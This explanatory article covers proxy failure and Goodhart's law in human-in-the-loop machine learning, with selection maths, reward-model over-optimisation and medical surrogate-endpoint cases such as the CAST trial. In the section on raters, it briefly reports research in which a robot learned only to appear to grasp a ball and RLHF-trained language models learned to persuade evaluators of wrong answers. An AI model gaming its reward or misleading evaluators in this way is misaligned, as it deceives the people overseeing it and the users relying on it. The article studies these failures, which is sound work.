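# Proxy failure in human-in-the-loop machine learning: when optimising a stand-in signal does not help the application

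## Human-in-the-loop pipelines and the signals they optimise

Human-in-the-loop machine learning builds a model through repeated rounds in which people supply labels, corrections, ratings or design choices. A hospital that wants software to flag suspicious moles might pay dermatologists to label a few thousand photographs, train a model on them, send back the photographs on which the model does worst, and train again on the new labels. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the aim of the field as an accurate prediction model at minimum cost. The hospital's aim is to miss fewer cancers, but it measures accuracy on labelled photographs because it can get that number the same day.

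The *outcome* is the result that the work should improve in the real application, here fewer missed cancers. A *proxy* is a measurable signal that the builders optimise in place of the outcome, here accuracy on the photographs. If both are on the same scale, the *discrepancy* is the proxy's value minus the outcome's. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the builders select or adjust options to raise the proxy. Picking the best of 10,000 candidate models applies more pressure than picking the best of 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the relation as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. They express pressure as the fraction of options kept after ranking them by M.

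### The stages of a pipeline

Before collecting data, the team decides what the model should predict. The operators of a video site want to recommend videos that people are glad to have watched, but their logs hold clicks and minutes, so the model predicts those. Annotators then label examples, and the team tracks inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label. The team then cleans the data. *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2026) describes one framework in which users detect, repair and validate errors interactively. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which data work takes about 80% of a data scientist's time, but this figure has circulated since at least 2012 and is best read as meaning most of their time.

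Developers of large language models have far more text than anyone could read, so they select it automatically. A classifier scores each document for its resemblance to a sample of trusted writing, and the team keeps those that score highly. Most state-of-the-art models depend on such filters, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). Engineers then tune the model by comparing versions on an offline metric, which is computed on stored data without exposing users to the model. Many teams also train on feedback: people judge outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. At deployment, teams usually run an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives some users the new system and others the old one.

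| Stage | What people supply | Signal the team usually watches | Outcome it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A decision about what to predict | Fit to a recorded quantity, such as clicks | What the users or the organisation need |
| Labelling | Labels | Inter-annotator agreement | Labels that are correct and useful for the task |
| Cleaning | Repairs and rules for spotting errors | Errors removed, or a data-quality score | A model that makes fewer mistakes in use |
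| Selecting data | Examples of "good" data | Classifier score of the retained data | Better performance on the tasks that matter |
| Tuning | Choices among settings and versions | Accuracy on held-out data | Performance on future cases |
| Training on feedback | Ratings and comparisons | Reward model score | Answers that are true and help the user |
| Deployment | Clicks, ratings, continued use | Short-run metrics in an A/B test | Long-run benefit, such as retention or health |

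The rows depend on each other. If annotators agree on a mistaken rule, the held-out data contain the same mistake, so tuning selects the version that reproduces it most faithfully. Someone who looks only at the tuning scores won't see the problem.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

Many outcomes arrive too late to guide a decision. A company may want to know whether a new ranking system keeps its subscribers for years, but it has to decide on the launch within weeks. Other outcomes cost too much to collect widely. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the examples of surveys, human labelling and purchases matched from offline records, which a company may be able to collect for only some of its users. Even a company with time and money may do better with a proxy, because long-term outcomes are noisy and respond weakly in the short term, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*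 (2023) notes. A two-week experiment can detect a change in weekly visits but may be unable to detect the matching change in retention.

Other outcomes are impossible to write down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of "being a good scientist". Institutions that cannot define it settle for the impact of the work, and since impact is also hard to measure, they count citations. The same paper points out that ordinary supervised learning also relies on a proxy, because the builder wants accuracy on all future data, which no one can observe, and optimises accuracy on a sample instead.

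This last case may resemble overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, but sources differ on how the two are related. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates them. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task, whereas in over-optimisation the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong task. The textbook's distinction is more useful for someone running a pipeline, because fresh held-out data will reveal overfitting but not a badly chosen target.

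### Goodhart's law

The general worry comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, hoping to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its system in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". He later told the story in an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart proposed a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

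Goodhart himself described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but others took it seriously. Keith Hoskin broadened it in 1996. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *‘Improving ratings’* (online 2009), which is about audit in British universities. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a later analysis by Hennessy and Goodhart of what happens when a machine-learning model evaluates an agent's actions.

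Strathern's 1997 wording is much stronger than Goodhart's original, which says only that regularities *tend* to collapse. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that in deep learning the measure is, by definition, the target. Read literally, Strathern's version would therefore imply that no trained model is useful. Many are, so the law must hold only under certain conditions, and identifying them requires looking at how proxies fail.

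### Four mechanisms

The standard classification is that of Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, who distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

Regressional failure is the simplest. When a proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. Suppose a team tunes 200 versions of a classifier, each of which would be right 80% of the time in use, and scores each on its own random sample of 1,000 items. The best score will be about 83.5% through luck alone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four, since in their simple model the options with high scores are still better, on average, than the rest, although their scores overstate how good they are.

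Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read low in winds beyond its limits, so a rule for predicting damage that was based on ordinary readings goes wrong in a storm. In a pipeline, the reward model is the obvious candidate for this failure because it learned from judgements of ordinary answers. After long training against it, the main model may produce answers unlike any that a rater saw, and the reward model can only score those by extrapolating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that weak optimisation may give no sign of the problem, so a cautious pilot may not reveal it.

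Causal failure requires someone to intervene on the system, whereas regressional and extremal failure require only selection. For example, annotators who read closely may tend to agree with each other. If a manager told to raise agreement adds a guideline to mark comments as harmless when in doubt, agreement will rise without anyone reading more closely. Manheim and Garrabrant give another example, a teacher who alters grades. In the surrogate paradox, an intervention raises a proxy associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

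Adversarial failure occurs when other people act on their own goals. If annotators get a bonus for matching the majority, some will guess what everyone else will say instead of reporting what they see. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such responses to incentives as "cobra effects", after a story they call "supposed", in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Outsiders can corrupt a signal even without a bonus. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes a video recommender that learns from human feedback, where the human may be an ally who corrects bad content or an adversary who supplies it.

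Real cases seldom fit only one category. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that stricter filtering of web text improved a language model's performance up to a point and then reduced it, and attributed the decline to regressional failure. That explanation looks incomplete, because with independent, normally distributed noise, a stricter filter would have kept raising the average quality of the surviving text. The decline suggests an additional cause, perhaps odd documents at the top of the score range or heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

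### Flat, stalled or falling

A metric can improve without helping the application in three situations, which call for different remedies. In one, the outcome never changed, as with the 200 equally good classifiers, so tuning against the same score would be wasted effort from the start.

The outcome can also improve and then level off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a case where the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the measure is the goal plus an independent, exponentially distributed discrepancy. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises to a plateau and stays there. They call this a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation is useless but does no harm beyond the resources it uses. In a strong Goodhart effect, the outcome gets worse as the proxy keeps improving, so the team should have stopped earlier.

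Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the categories somewhat differently, reserving "strong" for cases in which the goal approaches its minimum. They also add a benign case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-ranked options falls to zero while the goal keeps rising. In that case, a team that checked only whether the proxy still ranked its best candidates correctly would abandon it even though optimising it was still improving the goal.

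A toy example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how easily a rise and fall in true value can be mistaken for a modest gain. True value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero, and a budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ stay at or below 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises x alone and ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. That is a loss if it started from (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it started from (2, 2), worth 4. However, an optimiser that starts from (2, 2) and keeps y fixed until it reaches the budget limit will pass through (4, 2), which is worth 6. Anyone who measured true value only at the start and end would see the small gain but miss the rise to 6 and the loss of most of that improvement.

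Neth also describes a case in which optimising the proxy does no harm. True value is x + 2y, the budget caps x + y at 5, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy also maximises true value, even though the proxy ignores x. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, depending on what the optimiser has to give up to raise it.

### What the person in the loop can see

People have skills that automated checks lack, and *VILOD* (2025), a thesis on an image-labelling tool, lists their ability to handle ambiguity, context, subtle errors and rare cases. Whether they can use these skills to notice a proxy failure depends on what they are shown. An engineer choosing between tuned models sees a column of scores, while an annotator sees one item and a page of guidelines and never learns the eventual outcome, such as what happened to a patient. Natarajan and colleagues observe that developers typically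 judge human-in-the-loop systems from the system's side, by accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of items that the system flagged out of all those it should have). These measures are themselves proxies, so reviewing them does not directly check whether the system helps the application.

Raters are in an even more awkward position because their judgement is itself the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* recalls a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar result with text, where training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell.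 Hiring more raters of the same kind would have measured the same mistaken approval more precisely without closing the gap between approval and correctness.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the use of "human in the loop" as a safety label. They argue that learning loops are designed to improve a model's predictions, not to provide oversight. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Those studies concern people using finished systems, so they apply to training pipelines only indirectly, but they count against the assumption that adding a person can only help.

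Natarajan and colleagues describe a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, after which the software warns that the patient has diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because the patient had never mentioned the diabetes. In both cases, the physician has information about the outcome that the software lacks, and the authority to act on it. Few annotators have such information or authority.

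## How much selection a correlated proxy can bear

A team usually justifies a proxy by showing that it correlates with the outcome. The usefulness of that correlation depends on how hard the team then selects on the proxy. We can calculate this dependence with the model M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the outcome and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Let ε² be the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. If ξ is independent of G, the correlation between proxy and outcome is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), so a discrepancy that varies as much as the outcome (ε = 1) gives ρ ≈ 0.71.

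### Picking the best of N

Suppose a team generates N candidates, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates might be answers from a language model, settings for a training run or versions of a dataset. Assume for now that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed.

The winner's proxy score will lie, on average, E_N standard deviations above the mean, where E_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. When proxy and outcome are both normal in this way, a candidate that is k standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is on average ρk above the mean on the outcome. The team chose the winner by its proxy score alone, so nothing else about the choice alters that estimate. Therefore:

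expected gain in G = ρ × E_N × (standard deviation of G)

Breeders use the same relation to predict how much a generation will improve. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives this improvement as the product of the selection intensity, the correlation and the standard deviation of the breeding goal.

For N = 100, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists 5.015 as the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half of that, about 2.51. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of the outcome.

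| Candidates | E_N | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 |

Choosing from 10 candidates with the ρ = 0.9 proxy gives a better result than choosing from 100 with the ρ = 0.5 proxy. Matching what the ρ = 0.9 proxy achieves with 100 candidates would take about 180,000 candidates with the ρ = 0.5 proxy. With ρ = 0.1, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds less than 0.15 of a standard deviation. In this model, selecting on a weakly correlated proxy does no harm, but it wastes most of the effort.

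Proxy scores overstate the gain from selection. The measured gain is E_N standard deviations of M, and M varies more than G, so only a fraction ρ² of the measured gain is real. That fraction is 81% for ρ = 0.9, 25% for ρ = 0.5 and 1% for ρ = 0.1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well.

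The same paper shows how a team can end up worse off even when error is independent and normally distributed. If a proposed change lowers performance by e, and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53e on average, so the team adopts a change that seems to raise performance by about half of e but lowers it by e. The best-of-N formula compares the winner with the average candidate. If most candidates are worse than the existing system, the winner can beat that average and still be worse than the existing system.

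### The tail of the discrepancy

With normal, independent errors, stricter selection always raises the expected outcome, but with other distributions it may not. Suppose the team keeps every option whose proxy score exceeds some threshold. An option with a poor outcome passes only if its proxy score far overstates that outcome. The effect of stricter selection depends on how far the scores of the options that pass tend to exceed the threshold.

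If the discrepancy is normal, the typical excess shrinks as the required discrepancy grows, so poor options that pass only just clear the bar. If it is exponential, the average excess is the same whatever the requirement, which is why the outcome levels off in the exponential case described earlier. If it follows a power law, with density proportional to x^−β, the average excess over a requirement x is x/(β − 2), so it grows in proportion to the requirement. With β = 3.5 and a bar of 3, options with outcome 1 need a discrepancy of at least 2, and those that pass score 4.33 on average. Options with outcome 0 need a discrepancy of at least 3, and those that pass score 5 on average. The highest scores among the options that pass therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

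El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when this correlation among the selected options approaches zero, and strong when it turns negative. They prove that it turns negative when the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is independent and follows a power law. As selection tightens, the expected outcome first rises and then falls back towards the average without selection, because almost every option that passes a very high threshold does so through its discrepancy. Extreme selection therefore leaves the team about as well off as picking at random.

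They say trouble starts roughly when the fraction kept, α, falls to ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1). For ρ = 0.9 this is about 48% (they print 49%), and they conclude that a team should keep at least that fraction. For ρ = 0.99 the limit is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require ρ = 0.99995, which hardly any proxy in a real pipeline could reach.

Those figures are too pessimistic if one reads them as the points where the outcome starts to fall. They come from an approximation for very small discrepancies, and they leave out a factor that depends on β. For an evenly spread outcome, β = 3.5 and ρ = 0.9, a direct calculation gives these averages:

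| Share of options kept | Average outcome |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 48% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

A team that followed the 48% rule would miss a good part of the available gain. But a team that selected the top 1% would be well past the peak, and could not have told this from the correlation of 0.9. The rule is better taken as a warning that thick tails can matter at ordinary levels of selection.

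For the normal case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a much milder threshold. The correlation among the selected options stays clearly positive as long as the selected fraction α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). With ρ = 0.99, that is about one option in 50 billion. With ρ = 0.9 it is 12%, but selecting a smaller fraction than that does not reduce the average outcome. Among the top 1% by a normal proxy with ρ = 0.9, the correlation falls to about 0.54, while the average outcome is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

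The tail of the outcome matters too. If a few options are far better than the rest, a high proxy score may well reflect real merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the outcome and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the outcome has the thicker tail, the correlation among the selected options approaches 1. In an example where the discrepancy has the thicker tail, selection becomes harmful only at about one option in 4 million, whereas the α ≈ ε rule would put that point at one in 256.

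In their numerical result for a log-normal discrepancy, the expected outcome rises, falls, and then rises to a new high. They could not prove this and warn that the computation may be unreliable. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) implies that the second rise cannot last. When an independent error has a sufficiently heavy tail, as a log-normal does, and the outcome's tail is much lighter, the expected outcome must eventually return to the unselected average.

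### When the discrepancy depends on the outcome

The assumption that a proxy's error is independent of true quality is convenient but rarely plausible. A classifier that scores web pages for quality may be fairly accurate on ordinary articles but very inaccurate on spam, so that its largest errors fall on the worst pages. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore drop the assumption and work through two cases.

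In one, outcome and discrepancy are jointly normal with any covariance between them. If the outcome varies more than the discrepancy, the expected outcome rises without limit as selection tightens, and the covariance affects only how fast it rises. They correctly point out that a negative covariance implies a better outcome for a given proxy score. But a team with a fixed number of candidates will get a worse outcome on average, because negative covariance also makes very high scores rarer. If the outcome has variance 1 and the discrepancy 0.25, the correlation ρ between proxy and outcome is about 0.87 with a covariance of −0.25 and about 0.94 with a covariance of +0.25.

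Their other case has an exponentially distributed outcome, whose minimum is zero, and a power-law discrepancy that tends to be largest when the outcome is smallest. As the selection threshold rises, the expected outcome falls to zero, and surprisingly, it falls faster when the discrepancy has a *lighter* tail. Once the threshold is high, doubling it divides the expected outcome by 2^(b−1), where b is larger for lighter tails, so by 4 if b = 3 and by 16 if b = 5. This happens because, with a lighter tail, a very large discrepancy is plausible only for an option whose outcome is close to zero. Tail weight alone therefore doesn't predict how bad the result will be.

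El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the outcome, but has a thicker tail where the outcome is worse. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected outcome tends to minus infinity. A team that checked the proxy's bias and variance at every level of the outcome would not detect the problem.

The two papers can label the same behaviour differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify it by the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected, while Majka and El-Mhamdi classify it mainly by where the expected outcome ends up and call an effect weak if the outcome merely stays below its maximum.

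| Outcome and discrepancy | Expected outcome as selection tightens | Label by correlation (2024) | Label by final outcome (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform; independent exponential | Rises to a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Normal; independent normal | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform; independent power law | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Power law; independent power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising | None | None |
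| Exponential; dependent power law | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

Selection can also fail without heavy tails if the proxy's error depends on the outcome. Kwa and colleagues describe an outcome with a standard normal distribution and a proxy that is exact except for options within one standard deviation of the mean, where it has unbiased normal error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre options. They give the limiting outcome as zero, but it should be one, because options near the top of that band need less error to reach a high score. Either way, the outcome stays bounded, whereas with independent normal error it would grow without limit.

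Unequal spread of this kind turns up in real scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, had six reward models score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, a small number of samples favours the correct answers, because of their higher mean, and a large number favours the wrong ones, because of their wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

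n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

samples, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The formula is extremely sensitive. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the crossover comes at about 23 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it comes at about 270,000. Someone who estimated the two spreads slightly wrong could not say whether the danger was immediate or irrelevant.

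*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. If the proxy's error is normally distributed but its variance is largest at one particular level of the outcome, unlimited selection leads to that level, even if it is the worst one. In simulations where the variance was largest for the worst options, using the proxy to select from up to 512 candidates sometimes did worse than choosing at random. In one failing case, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

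### Real tails and finite budgets

Most of these theorems describe selection without limit, and their conclusions depend on the distribution of a quantity that few teams measure. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure it by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, but the distribution of one model's scores for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores and found none high enough to suggest a dangerous tail.

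This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the tail of M, and the theorems concern the tail of ξ. They also saw that their finding conflicted with the published curves in which heavy optimisation against a reward model lowers true quality, since light-tailed, independent error should not cause that decline. They favour the explanation that the error depends on the outcome, which seems right because others have since found that wrong answers have a wider spread.

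Whether a proxy fails in practice depends on how many candidates it is used to choose from. Gui and colleagues simulated selection with errors from Student's t distribution, whose tail becomes lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. In every version, the outcome eventually falls back to its average as the number of candidates grows. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the decline appeared within 512 candidates at all six correlations they tried, but with 30 it never appeared. Their rate formula implies that an error with 30 degrees of freedom would need about 3 × 10³² candidates to reach the stage that an error with 2.5 reaches by 512. Nobody will run a selection that large, so such a proxy is safe from this failure in practice.

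*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of distributions, including many heavy-tailed ones, the best proxy score among N samples can grow no faster than a power of log N. This rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues prove possible in regularised training, where the proxy can rise without limit while the model barely changes. However, the outcome may still fall back to average as the proxy slowly rises.

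A small trial may miss a proxy's failure altogether, because selecting the best of N candidates depends mostly on the top 1/N of scores. Suppose a proxy fails only within its top 0.1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove a bound which implies that this failure can change the average result of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the outcome's range. With best-of-10,000, however, practically every selected candidate comes from that top 0.1%.

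Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using real data with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. All six were on the same programming task. One reward model helped with two candidates but lost about 6 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse than random choice even with two candidates, and lost between 8 and 17 points. Checking whether high-scoring programs worked would have exposed those three.

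Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that because no one can write down the true goal, no one can know the tail of the discrepancy or find the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong effect a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out, so it is unlikely to have the thinner tail. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Their claim about the default goes further than the evidence, since 59 of the 65 combinations above showed no such failure, at least up to 32 candidates. People can also check an outcome they cannot define, by running the program or following up the patient. The claim about the breaking point is better supported, because neither a sample of 32 answers per prompt nor a correlation measured across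 all of them can show what would happen with 10,000.

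## Why an intervention can raise the proxy and lower the outcome

The best-of-N calculations describe a team choosing among existing candidates. But much of the work on a pipeline, such as writing a new annotation guideline, tightening a filter or changing a training setting, alters the process that generates both the proxy and the outcome. These changes are interventions, and a correlation between the proxy and the outcome in past data does not show what effect they will have.

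Suppose that subscribers who fill in a profile stay with a service longer than those who leave it blank, and the company makes the profile compulsory. Every new subscriber now has a profile, but casual subscribers are no more committed than before, and a few people give up at the form. The original correlation was real, but it arose because the people who chose to fill in a profile were already more likely to stay.

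Medicine has long had this problem, because regulators approve some drugs based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives an example where this worked: US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance for its effect on blood glucose, and it later proved to reduce cardiovascular deaths too. The paper's other example, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, reduced visible plaque in the brain but did not help patients. A worse case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients.

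### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who develop frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats. In 1987 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients to test whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

CAST is an unusually clean test of a proxy because the investigators knew, before the randomised comparison began, that a drug improved the proxy in every patient they were comparing. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. According to the archived trial summary *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only patients who tolerated a drug and whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. By March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 people, of whom 1,727 had passed this stage and been randomised.

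The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until it too produced excess deaths.

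A team that tracked only the extra beats would have recorded a success in every patient it randomised. However, CAST does not show that these drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later over-generalised the result from a narrow group of heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Even a well-measured effect on the outcome may not hold in other populations.

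Few proxies fail as badly as the extra heartbeats did, but many are much less useful than their correlation suggests. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a surrogate used in breast cancer, the complete disappearance of the tumour after drug treatment given before surgery. In data from 12 trials and 11,955 patients, those whose tumour disappeared had relapses and other bad events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the surrogate was almost no help in predicting which treatments would prevent those events, because a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on them.

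A company's logs have the same limitation as the comparison between patients. The company can see from them that heavy users stay longer, for instance, but it needs a series of past experiments to estimate whether changes that increased use also increased retention.

### Effects that bypass the proxy

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might be misleading. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? If the answer to any of these is yes, the treatment could improve the surrogate and still worsen the outcome.

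The direct effect is the easiest to put into numbers. In a simple linear model,

effect on outcome = a × b + c

where a is how much the intervention raises the proxy, b is how much the outcome improves per unit of proxy, and c is the effect that bypasses the proxy. Suppose reminder emails produce 2 extra visits a month, each extra visit raises retention by half a percentage point, and irritation at the emails lowers retention by 1.5 points. Retention then falls by half a point, although visits rise and visits really do help. A stricter text filter has a direct effect as well: whatever it does for the average quality score, it leaves the model less text to learn from.

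Toxicity is the obvious possible cause of the deaths in CAST, but the investigators could not establish how the drugs killed people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives the better-understood example of warfarin, a blood thinner that prevents strokes but can cause severe bleeding. It also includes a constructed example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, improving the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, and the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points, yet the treatment's direct effect leaves 23.5% of people worse off.

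### Hidden common causes

A proxy and an outcome may move together because something else drives both. For example, close reading may increase both annotator agreement and the number of correct labels. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of subscription streaming services, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription. Suppose that people with plenty of free time watch 5 hours a week more than others, that free time by itself makes them 15 percentage points more likely to stay, and that each extra hour of watching makes people 1 point less likely to stay. In the logs, the heavier viewers' retention will be 10 points higher, or 2 points per extra hour. A team that uses autoplay to add an hour of viewing will therefore expect retention to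 rise by 2 points, but it will fall by 1.

Randomising the change does not remove this error. An A/B test correctly measures autoplay's effect on viewing because the people who get autoplay resemble those who do not. But the test does not randomise viewing hours themselves, so the team still has to convert hours into retention using the old, misleading relation. As Bibaut and colleagues note, this problem also undermines the popular method of combining many short-term signals into one predicted outcome. Adding signals helps with effects that bypass any single signal, but it may not remove the influence of free time.

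### Effects that differ between groups

The paradox can arise even when raising the proxy improves the outcome and the intervention affects the outcome only through the proxy. Suppose a video service tests a new home page on 1,000 users. 900 are secure subscribers who watch 90 minutes a day, and 100 are at risk of leaving and watch 30 minutes. The new page promotes long series. The secure users like them and watch more, while the at-risk users have more trouble finding the short videos they came for.

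| Group | Users | Change in daily use | Retained, old page | Retained, new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 900 | +10 minutes | 891 (99%) | 891 (99%) |
| At risk | 100 | −20 minutes | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | +7 minutes | 951 (95.1%) | 941 (94.1%) |

Mean use rises by 7 minutes, but the service loses ten subscribers. An analyst who fitted a straight line to use and retention under the old page would have predicted that retention would rise to about 99.7%. Bibaut and colleagues describe the same pattern as a possibility on a streaming platform, but don't claim to have measured a case.

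If use accounts for the whole change in retention, the arithmetic has a simple form. Let a be the change in a user's minutes and b the effect of one minute on that user's chance of staying. The average effect on the outcome is then

mean(a × b) = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b)

For at-risk users, b is 0.5 percentage points per minute, since they lost 20 minutes and their outcome fell by 10 points. For secure users, we can set b to zero. Across all users, the mean change in minutes is 7 and the mean b is 0.05, and their product is a gain of 0.35 points. The covariance is −1.35 because the users who gained minutes didn't benefit from them, so the total is a loss of 1 point. A dashboard that shows only averages omits the covariance.

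*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a hypothetical example from Chen and colleagues that combines differing effects with a hidden common cause. In 70% of patients, a drug raises the chance of a normal heart rhythm from 2% to 99%. These patients are robust, and their survival rate is 99% with a normal rhythm and 98% with an abnormal one. The other 30% are fragile, and 98% of them survive with a normal rhythm but none survive with an abnormal one. The drug lowers their chance of a normal rhythm from 98% to 79%. Across all patients, the drug raises the share with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points, and a normal rhythm improves survival by 30 points on average, but survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5% with the drug.

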